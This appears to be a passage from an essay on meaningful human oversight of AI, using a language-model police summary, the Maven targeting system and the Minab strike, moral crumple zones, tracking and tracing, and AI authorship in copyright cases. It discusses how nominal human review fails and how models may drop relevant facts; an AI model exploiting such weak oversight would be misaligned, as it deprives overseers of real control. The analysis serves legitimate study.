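SCHUFA offers another approach, because the court did not decide the case on the label "preparatory" alone. The judgment applies to police investigations only by analogy, since they are governed not by the GDPR but by a separate EU directive with a similar rule on automated decisions. The judgment's three conditions are still a useful test.

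It is doubtful that a summary is a "decision", because a plain account of a fight, unlike a credit score, need not evaluate a person. But the GDPR's preamble lists behaviour among the personal aspects that automated processing may evaluate, and a summary that describes somebody as "aggressive" evaluates their behaviour.

Whether the second condition is met depends on what the officer does. If the officer compares the summary with the statements and settles the wording, the summary isn't solely automated. If the officer approves it unread, or the software files it after an hour, there is a good argument that it is solely automated. The rule would therefore be most likely to protect the man in the red jacket when the officer hadn't checked the summary.

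The third condition requires significant effects, and here "draws strongly" can mean either relying on a text for all one's information or letting it determine the answer. A supervisor who has only the summary relies on it for every fact, but the summary may still leave the supervisor to decide what those facts justify. A low credit score, by contrast, points towards refusal.

An experiment could help separate the two. Suppose a force shows 100 supervisors a summary that mentions the push, and another 100 a summary that omits it. If 30 in the first group and 90 in the second recommend a charge, the choice of summary has a large effect on the suspect, but if 85 and 90 do, the effect is small. This matters more when a language model writes the summary, because it can produce different summaries from the same statements. If it mentions the push in six drafts out of ten, whether the man faces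 a charge may depend on chance.

The court's argument about a gap in protection applies only partly here. OQ's bank couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA held the information. The police already have the witness statements, so they can check and correct the summary. But they probably can't give the suspect a reliable account of why the model left out the push.

The reasoning in SCHUFA could reasonably extend to a preparatory text if the decision-maker relies on no other source in practice, a different but equally plausible text would often have changed the decision, and nobody who knew the underlying material decided the final wording. The court hasn't gone that far. Its ruling concerned a numerical score that one company sent to another, and a judge could limit it to similar cases.

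### The final decision in a targeting system

The difference between preparing a decision and making it matters most in war. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

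According to press reports, Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

The cause of the strike is still disputed. American officials cited by journalists blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether any AI system selected or ranked the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they spent on it. Outdated intelligence can also mislead a military that uses no AI.

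The number of strikes isn't enough to judge how careful the review was. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if one officer had approved them all. But fifty officers on duty throughout could have given each target more than an hour, and planners may have prepared some targets weeks earlier.

Even if a human did make every final decision, that assurance covers only the last step. It means somebody approved every strike, so a human was in the loop in the strict sense. It leaves open who chose the candidate targets, who checked the age of the images, and whether the approver could see anything the software had left out. If a file wrongly describes a school as a military building, an officer who studies only that file may approve the strike even after an hour's careful thought. The officer is in the same position as the police supervisor with the summary,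 but far more is at stake.

Directive 3000.09 may not help here because it governs weapon systems, and software that prepares a list of targets for others to strike with ordinary aircraft and missiles isn't obviously part of one. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does include functions that identify or rank possible targets for an operator, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them. But even if the directive applies, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't specify how much of the underlying intelligence a person has to examine. The AI Act doesn't cover systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

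### Who takes the blame

A person who approves a decision is easy to blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technological system. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light suggested that a valve had closed when it had stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had misunderstood what was happening.

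The police officer could end up in a similar position. If a misleading summary leads to a wrongful charge, the force can point to the officer's approval and may not mention that it gave the officer 40 summaries to approve that morning.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore give governments an excuse to use faulty algorithms. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit its case to public review.

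Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that regulators often add people carelessly, but they think regulators can do better. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they add a human to supply an ability that an algorithm lacks, and forget that the combination will have problems of its own. For example, a person may be good at spotting unusual cases but much worse at it after approving 200 ordinary ones.

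Their remedy is to regulate the whole human-machine system, starting with a clear statement of what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles:

- corrective, to fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation;
- resilience, to keep the system safe when something fails;
- justificatory, to give reasons for a decision;
- dignitary, to respect the person whom the decision affects;
- accountability, to give others somebody to hold responsible;
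- stand-in, to show that a human or human values have a place in the process;
- friction, to slow the process down;
- "warm body", to preserve somebody's job;
- interface, to help people deal with the system.

The crumple zone may result from a mismatch between the role operators are said to have and the one they can perform. A police force might tell the public that its officers have a corrective role while giving them only enough time for an accountability role. If the force had to name the role, it would also have to explain how officers could fulfil it while making 40 approvals in a morning. Crootof and colleagues say regulators have dealt with human-machine systems more successfully in railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and they recommend attention to technical design, human limitations and the organisation around the operator.

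This is a good reply to Elish's complaint about responsibility without power, because a regulator can require an employer to give reviewers that power. It answers Green only if somebody tests whether the support works. If people still couldn't do a well-designed job, the reviewer would be just as exposed to blame.

The corrective role is also harder to specify for a summary than for a railway signal. A police force can't list every acceptable way to describe the push, but it can specify a procedure, such as reading the statements first and noting where witnesses disagree. Some of the other roles depend less on a correct answer. An officer who has read the statements can explain to the suspect's lawyer why the push has its own sentence, even though another good officer would have put it in a subordinate clause.

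## Meaningful human control: answering to human reasons

The philosophical account of meaningful human control concerns reasons such as those an officer might give a suspect's lawyer for how a summary treats the push. Under this account, which doesn't explicitly require a human in the loop, people control a system if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and somebody understands the system well enough to answer for it.

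The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks. Many governments agreed that humans should keep control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what made control "meaningful". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes one based on a theory of moral responsibility.

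### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, meaning that the process leading to the action responds moderately well to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see a strong reason to go outside and help somebody but be unable to act on it, so the process isn't responsive enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put there. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin are still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

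Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems made up of machines and the people who design, deploy and use them. They turn responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

A system tracks the relevant human reasons if its behaviour fits them and would have differed accordingly had they been different. The system also has to track the facts that bear on those reasons, such as whether children are near a target. Its responsiveness must be demonstrable, though it needn't be perfectly reliable.

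Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. In one well-known example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified the pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the way a thermometer works: the mercury should move with the temperature and stay still when only the humidity changes.

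Tracking therefore requires more than influence. Chiodo and colleagues describe a machine that does the opposite of what a person answers. Its behavior would vary with that person's reasons, but always in the wrong direction.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here because nobody meets both conditions.

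### Why the loop doesn't settle the matter

An operator can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of somebody whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The system may need the operator to push the button, but the operator would push it even if there were good reasons not to. The same is true of an officer who approves every summary without reading it.

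Control can also exist with nobody in the loop. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following NATO's procedures when deciding where to deploy a weapon, even if no operator took part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller needn't be close to the outcome in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. The commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, the civilians nearby, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that place, its resistance to tampering and how quickly somebody could switch it off. In 2026 Wood, of the Hamburg University of Technology, also argued that militaries may sometimes use weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time.

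The idea is less contentious when applied to traffic. If a self-driving car can't interact safely with cyclists, planners can give it a lane that cyclists don't use. Similarly, a police force might allow its software to summarise reports of lost umbrellas but not witness statements about a fight. The force would then have some control over the harm a bad summary could do, without anyone having to approve each one.

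Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, can satisfy both conditions. The weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons, and the commander is clearly to blame.

### Proximal and distal reasons

In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so in one sense he still had control. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses the crash to explain why being able to brake isn't enough for meaningful human control.

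They arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, like the intention to brake. Distal reasons are more general and further from it, like the plan to get home safely or the social norms behind traffic law. The distance is relative. A vehicle on Mars might take 14 minutes to respond to somebody on Earth who wants to steer it away from a crater, but that intention is still proximal compared with the purpose of the mission.

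The Tesla responded to the driver's proximal reasons but not to his distal reason of arriving alive. It failed to recognise the lorry, and it had no fallback, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane, for a driver who ignored repeated warnings.

A language model can fail in the same way. If the officer asks for one page in chronological order, the model will probably produce it, and so respond to proximal reasons. The distal reasons include giving the supervisor a fair basis for deciding what to do next, and a chronological page can still leave out the push. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cat in boots and gets one. The paper calls this kind of tracking "extremely impoverished" because the picture can match the request without responding to the user's reasons for wanting it.

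The officer could put some distal reasons in the prompt, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, doubt that anyone can list them all beforehand. Some may not exist yet, since people often work out what they want while writing.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human and relevant. They may belong to a user, a designer, a lawmaker or somebody else, and these people may disagree. The officer wants to finish the paperwork, the supervisor wants to know whether to recommend a charge, and the man in the red jacket wants somebody to mention the push. The police still have to decide whose reasons the software should track, a moral and political choice that the tracking condition doesn't settle.

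There is also a dispute about which kind of reason counts. A motivating reason is one a person acts on, while a normative reason is one that actually counts in favour of the action. An officer convinced of the man's guilt may be motivated to leave out the push, but the push bears on who started the fight, which is a normative reason to include it.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. On that view, a model that obligingly dropped the push would fail the tracking condition, which seems right. But in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) objects that ignoring people's actual motives can also be wrong. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. This is a terrible decision, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse.

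A model that tracked only normative reasons could also leave people with very little control in the ordinary sense. It might write excellent summaries that nobody at the police station could get it to change, so the police would depend on the model's judgement of what was good. A more plausible arrangement is for the model to follow the officer's wishes within limits set by the officer's duties.

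Those duties also help with another of Veluwenkamp's worries, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues discuss. If everybody has the reason to mention the push, a system that tracks it doesn't show us whose reasons it is tracking, or who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles make certain reasons theirs. For example, a research supervisor has a reason to make time for students that a stranger doesn't have. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where somebody has such a role. A police officer does, but a person who asks a chatbot for a poem about the sea probably doesn't.

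### Does the summary track the right reasons?

A police force could test its software by changing one thing at a time and comparing the summaries.

| Change | What a system that tracks the relevant reasons should do |
|---|---|
| The officer explains that the supervisor will use the summary to consider a charge | Make sure the push is clear |
| A third witness reports the push | Give the push more weight without being asked |
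| The officer adds "please" to the request | Treat the push as before |
| The statements arrive in a different order | Treat the push as before |

The force would need many drafts for each version, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. If the push appears in 50 of 100 drafts after a general request, but in 95 once the officer mentions the charge, the model is responding to a stated reason. If the number falls to 60 when the two witnesses who saw the push come last in the file, the model is also responding to the order of the witnesses, which nobody would regard as a reason.

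Language models respond to stated reasons, which is much of their appeal, but they can also respond to wording unrelated to anyone's reasons, such as the prompts that Bhargava and colleagues' search algorithms found. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier, and no ordinary user would type such prompts, so the result doesn't show how often a current model would mishandle a police summary. In more ordinary use, Cao notes, a system's response to users' corrections of a draft can be unstable, and later drafts may return to its default style.

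Unstated reasons are harder to assess. A model trained on extensive legal writing may identify a push as relevant to self-defence even if the officer doesn't mention self-defence. In this respect it may do better than the weapons Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind. But it can't respond to an earlier threat between the two men if the only record of that threat is in a file it hasn't seen.

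Checking one summary can't show whether the model tracks the right reasons. The model might include the push only because one witness described it at length, just as the wolf program relied on snow. An officer who compared the summary with the statements would find nothing wrong. But the model might leave an equally important push out of the next summary because the witness mentioned it in four words.

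Even so, human review can help satisfy the tracking condition, because the system includes the people who use it. If the model leaves the push out of the summary and the officer adds it back, the officer and the model together have responded to that reason. An officer who approves the summary without reading it doesn't make the system any more responsive to reasons than the model already was.

Sometimes the relevant reasons don't settle what the system should do. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between becoming a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better, but they aren't exactly equal in value either, so it would be odd to decide by tossing a coin. Kozlovski argues that existing proposals for tracking don't deal with such cases.

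Whether to give the push its own sentence or a subordinate clause may be a choice of this kind. One response, which Kozlovski takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that people can create a reason for an option by committing to it. An officer can do this by considering both versions and picking one. Accepting whichever version the model produced isn't a comparable commitment, even if the wording on file is identical.

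### Who understands a general-purpose model?

Tracing is difficult for a general-purpose model because the relevant knowledge is spread across several people. Its developers know how they trained it but may never have heard of this police force. The officer knows about the fight but may not know whether the model tends to drop minority accounts. The manager who bought the software may know little about either. Their combined knowledge doesn't satisfy the condition, which requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility.

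Whether anyone qualifies depends on what "understand" means. Kozlovski notes that the account deliberately leaves this vague, so it could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if a person can't understand how the behaviour unfolds. If that meant explaining why a language model produced each phrase, probably nobody would qualify. Cao requires only that people understand the AI's role, capabilities and limitations well enough for the task.

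Cao's standard is more sensible for the police summary. An officer might meet it after working through 200 test summaries, learning which errors are common and accepting responsibility for the final text. But that understanding would cover only one use of the model. If a colleague started using it to draft interview questions, or the supplier replaced it with a new version, the officer would have to relearn some of this.

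An explanation of the model's inner workings may matter less here than it does for a recommendation. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant because accredited software advised it. The software is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons, so Herbert can't see that he is discriminating. The police officer, by contrast, can read the statements and discover that the push is missing without learning why the model left it out. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility.

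The officer still needs a chance to gain this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. A police force that bans officers from testing the software, or gives them two minutes per summary, can't satisfy tracing by writing the officers' names on a form.

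### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments on whether ordinary people assign blame as these theories suggest. Participants read about an AI triage system that wrongly classed a patient as low priority, leading to a preventable death. They then rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse operating it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

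In the first experiment, each of 260 participants read a version with the nurse in, on or out of the loop. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop. Ratings for out of the loop differed from both, by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. Ratings of the AI hardly changed. It makes sense that participants didn't distinguish between a nurse in the loop and one on it, since either could have prevented the death.

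The second experiment had 520 participants and also varied whether the system satisfied tracking and tracing. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. The abstract calls this effect pronounced, but after setting aside the other factors, it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board. There was no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse.

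The result for the nurse is troubling because a badly designed system can prevent its operator from understanding enough to be fairly blamed. This result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. The experiments measured opinions about blame, so they can't show who deserved it. They also used a priority category instead of generated text, and people might judge an officer who approved a misleading summary differently.

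### Is the account too vague to apply?

The most common objection to meaningful human control is that nobody can tell whether a system has it. Liu and Xu report that the term still has no generally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The 2018 account is more precise, but it relies on "relevant" reasons, "sufficient" responsiveness and "proper" understanding. A military that wanted to approve a bad system could interpret all three loosely.

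Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the requirements have to vary with the context. A care robot should respond to a patient's distress more readily than a shop robot responds to a customer's, and neither needs to be designed around the laws of war. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees, so they are useful for comparing two designs even if nobody can say exactly where meaningful control begins.

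Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the account more practical with four properties that designers can work towards:

- an explicit statement of the situations in which the system may operate, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do;
- compatible representations, in the people and the AI, of the task and of each other's abilities;
- enough ability and authority for people to act on their responsibility;
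- explicit links between the AI's actions and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The easiest requirement to apply to the police summary is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A supervisor who can approve the summary but can't see the statements has authority without the ability to use it well. The force should give the supervisor the statements or stop treating the supervisor's approval as a check on accuracy.

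The explicit links require records, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition. For AI-assisted writing, *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes documenting the process and having AI models compile the account immediately after each session, since reconstructing it later is impractical. A similar record could show that the officer asked for the push and that the summary changed as a result. A model's account alone would be weak evidence of the officer's judgement, so the force should also keep the original prompts and drafts.

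These replies make the account usable, but applying it still requires judgement. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that the moral limits of a system's use will remain blurred, partly because people disagree about morality. Much of the practical work concerns vehicles, including a 2026 Delft dissertation, Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. Road users agree that a car shouldn't hit a lorry, but a police force has no comparable standard for how prominent the push should be in a summary. It would have to decide which reasons its summaries should respond to before it could test whether they do.

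## Prompting, choosing and editing: when is the result the person's own?

Copyright officials make a similar judgement when somebody applies to register a picture or story that an AI model helped to make. They have to decide whether the applicant controlled the work enough to be its author. Their decisions concern credit and exclusive rights rather than safety, but they also address how much control a person has over output whose correct form nobody specified beforehand.

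### Ideas, expression and a cat in a robe

American copyright law protects an author's expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint an elephant at sunset, but they may not copy someone else's painting of one. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to generative AI. Its main question is whether the person or the system determined the expression.

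An author can leave the physical work to somebody else, within limits. In one case that the report cites, a plaintiff told a printer in detail how to rescale and relabel a collection of maps. The court treated the plaintiff as the author because the printer had only transcribed the plaintiff's expression. In another case, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed directions. An appeals court held that the directions were only ideas and did not make the charity a joint author.

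The U.S. Copyright Office thinks prompts are more like the charity's directions. It concluded that prompts alone didn't give users enough control to make them authors, given the technology generally available in January 2025. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with fog, highly detailed wood and various lighting effects. The picture had the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wood. The cat's breed, colouring and pose came from Gemini, as did the human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different picture.

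The Office considers that revising the prompt doesn't make the result the user's own, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice and getting more pictures to choose from. The time this takes is irrelevant, since American copyright depends on originality, not hard work. The Office adds that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which further reduces the user's control over the result.

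Other contributions can make a person the author of part of a work:

| What the person does | Example in the report | What the person can own |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a prompt | The bespectacled cat | Perhaps the wording of the prompt, but not the picture |
| Supplies their own work | A drawing of a mask with roses, which an AI system made photorealistic | The parts of the drawing still visible in the result |
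| Selects and arranges several outputs | A comic book with human text and AI images | The text and the arrangement, but not the images |
| Edits an output | Replacing the trail in a picture of a meadow with a stream | The changes, if they are original enough |

The person's own work has to remain recognisable. The Office registered the drawing of the mask because its outline, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems were clear in the final picture. It refused to register a photograph that an AI system had repainted in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the result didn't clearly show what the photographer had contributed.

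### Thaler and Allen

In 2018, Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of train tracks entering a portal. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the only author. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid*, he stated in the application that the machine had created the picture autonomously.

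The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. An appeals court also upheld it on 18 March 2025, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The appeals court reasoned that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without giving reasons, according to California Insider's *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI*.

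*Thaler v. Perlmutter* settles very little about control. Thaler had said that no human made the picture, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a human would need to do to count as the author.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that question. In 2022 Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state art competition. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney produced four pictures each time. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and picked one of those. He then enlarged it and retouched it in Photoshop.

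The Office agreed that Allen's retouching had added something creative, and offered to consider registering his own contributions if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. Allen refused and sued. He has said he spent more than 110 hours refining his prompts, and he claims in his lawsuit that he studied how each word and its position affected Midjourney's output, as the design magazine BluPrint reported. Both sides have asked the court to decide the case without a trial, Allen in August 2025 and the Office in January 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) listed the case as pending in March 2026 and noted that neither the Office nor the courts had set a clear threshold for how much a human must contribute.

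### Counting prompts in Beijing and Tokyo

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite conclusion about a picture made with Stable Diffusion, another image generator. Like the American courts, it required a human author, but it decided that the person who had used the generator was the author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court relied on the user's selection of more than 150 prompts and on later adjustments. It thought these choices showed "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

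American officials might regard the same 150 prompts as ideas rather than expression. The Beijing court thought the prompts and adjustments had shaped the picture enough to make it the user's own, so the disagreement is partly about the facts. It is also about how detailed a choice must be to count as expression.

Japanese guidelines from 2024 are closer to the Beijing court's position. They consider how much detail the user's instructions contain, how many attempts the user made, how the user chose among the results, and any changes the user later made by hand. Allen's 624 attempts would therefore be relevant in Japan, although the US Copyright Office dismisses them as mere effort.

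If a computer generates a work with no human author, a British law that predates generative AI assigns authorship to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. That person doesn't need to have controlled the work's expression. When the British government reviewed the law in 2022, no court had yet applied it to AI.

Any test that gives credit for prompting needs a record of the prompts. Allen refused to show his to the Copyright Office and described them only in general terms, saying for instance that they covered tone, composition and use of colour. Without the prompts and the pictures they produced, nobody else can tell whether he was guiding Midjourney towards something or waiting for a picture he liked.

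### Does unpredictability rule out control?

Much of the case against prompters depends on the variety of results they get. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is the author of an output only if they control its expression.
2. The same prompt can produce many different outputs.
3. If a person's instructions could have produced many different outputs, the person doesn't control the expression.
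4. Therefore, a person who only writes prompts isn't the author.

The second premise isn't always true. Midjourney lets users set the "seed", a number that determines the random noise from which it builds a picture, and the same prompt and seed then produce nearly identical pictures. But making the output predictable doesn't by itself give the user any more control, because a user who types "123" as the seed still hasn't chosen the cat's breed.

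The third premise is false as a general rule. The U.S. Copyright Office says the issue is the degree of control, not the predictability of the result. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running in a forest can't predict which animal will walk past, but can still own the photograph. The Office explains that the photographer chose the angle, location, shutter speed and exposure. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where each splash of paint would land, but he chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition.

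Unpredictability therefore removes a person's control only over the details they leave open. Suppose a user runs the cat prompt a hundred times. If every cat wears glasses, and the glasses disappear when the user deletes the word "bespectacled", the user controls the glasses. If the breed keeps changing, the user doesn't control the breed. A feature can also stay constant without the user controlling it. For example, every cat might be a tabby because the model usually draws tabbies.

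This gives the Office a better argument than the one about dice. The prompt controls some features of the picture, but "a cat in glasses" is closer to an idea than to a particular expression of it. The user would need to control much finer details to own the picture. Whether a long enough prompt could give the user that control depends on the model, and the Office accepts that future systems might allow it.

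Film directors are a harder case for the Copyright Office, because a director may not act, operate the camera or build the sets, and a good actor will sometimes do something the director hadn't imagined. The Office says that a person who commissions a human artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's work. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office never clearly explains why an AI user with enough influence over the result can't do the same.

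The U.S. Copyright Office gives a partial answer in its brief against Allen. The Office saw no evidence that Midjourney used his earlier prompts when it processed the last one. In its view, he could only accept each picture whole or ask for another. A director, by contrast, can ask for one line to be quieter and keep everything else, and would have far less control if every such request meant a new cast and a new set.

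But the earlier prompts may have influenced Allen. If he learned which words Midjourney responded to, he wasn't just rolling dice, because dice don't respond to words. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes his position as a claim that the prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he had in mind. In Vafa and colleagues' experiments, people barely improved over five attempts to reproduce a picture, which gives some reason to doubt that he learned much, but Allen had many more chances to learn. He also chose a picture for Midjourney to vary, so at least one of his choices affected what came next.

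The comparison with a director is also becoming more favourable to users. The Office's brief says the case doesn't concern models released from early 2025 onwards, some of which can edit a picture step by step in response to plain English. With these, a user can change the cat's robe and leave the rest alone, instead of only accepting or rejecting the whole picture.

### Choosing something you didn't make

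Some people who submitted comments for the Office's report argued that a user becomes the author by recognising a good result and adopting it. They had some legal support. In a 1951 case about engravings, an American court said that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accidental variation and own it. The National Law Review likewise notes that many artists incorporate small random acts into their work.

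Daniel Gervais, a law professor whose comment the Office quotes, imagines going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance. He might find one that matches his idea perfectly, but he wouldn't be its author. Choosing a picture from Midjourney's grid is more like choosing that painting than like the engraver keeping an accidental slip, because the engraver made the rest of the plate.

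The number of candidates makes little difference. Allen's 624 rounds would have produced at least 2,496 pictures, but choosing one of them conveys only about 11 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in a detailed picture. Choosing and arranging many pictures, as the maker of the comic book did, can count as authorship because the person made the arrangement, but the person owns only that arrangement.

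Selection has more influence when each choice affects the next set of options. Someone who picks the gloomiest of four pictures, asks for variations and repeats this ten times may end up with a picture that the original prompt would almost never have produced. The Office gives little weight to this possibility. It seems a mistake to treat ten such choices like one choice from a gallery, although the person may still not have determined any particular shape or colour.

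### Reasons that develop during the work

Writers often discover what they want to say by reading a bad draft, so a test based only on an author's original plan would exclude a lot of ordinary creative work. Cao therefore objects to basing authorship on who had the first idea or wrote the first prompt, and asks whether the person's reasons shaped the work as it developed.

Starting a work and deciding how it turns out are also separate forms of control. *MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025), a framework based on a review of 172 papers, distinguishes initiative (contributing without waiting for a request) from autonomy (choosing one's own creative actions) and authority (making decisions and directing the process). If a person gives a storytelling program a theme and can't adjust the story afterwards, the person has the initiative but the program has the autonomy. If a drawing program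 keeps suggesting ideas that the artist is free to change or ignore, the program has the initiative and the artist has the autonomy.

Meaningful human control normally requires a system to respond to human reasons. Cao adapts this requirement to creative work, where the reasons may not exist at the start, and calls the result "dynamic-reflexive tracking". It has four conditions:

- Reasons can form and change over time, in response to new material and unexpected results.
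- The person takes up these changes reflectively, by assessing them and accepting, rejecting or reinterpreting them.
- The changes affect the trajectory of the work, so that later choices are different because of them.
- The person can contest the system's output and redirect the work, including in directions the system hasn't offered.

Cao also keeps the tracing condition, so somebody must be able to answer for the key choices, but they don't have to explain every choice in words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" can count as a reason if it consistently leads the person to reject or revise things and remains open to later reflection. The reasons don't have to come entirely from the person either, since teachers, markets and other artists influence everybody's judgement.

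### Forty rounds of prompting

Suppose a woman wants a poem about the sea in memory of her father, a fisherman. She asks a chatbot for something sad, and it writes about storms. She asks for smaller waves and fewer adjectives. The ninth draft includes an empty mooring, and she realises that she wants a poem about her mother waiting on the shore, not one about drowning.

She considers whether this is true to her family or just a pretty image, then keeps the mooring but not the lighthouse that comes with it. From the tenth round on, she rejects every storm. The model keeps adding a final verse in which the mother finds peace. The daughter removes it three times, because her mother never found peace, and then asks for an ending the model hasn't suggested, a list of household jobs that breaks off halfway. The later drafts build towards that list. After forty rounds she has the poem she wants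 and can explain most of the important choices in it.

She meets all four conditions. Her reason for writing changed in round nine, she examined the change, it altered the next 31 drafts, and she was able to reject the ending the model suggested.

A man with the same aim also enters forty prompts. He repeats "more moving", "more vivid" and "try again" in various orders, and stops at the fortieth draft because it sounds professional. The draft happens to mention an empty mooring. When a friend praises that line, the man says it represents his father's absence.

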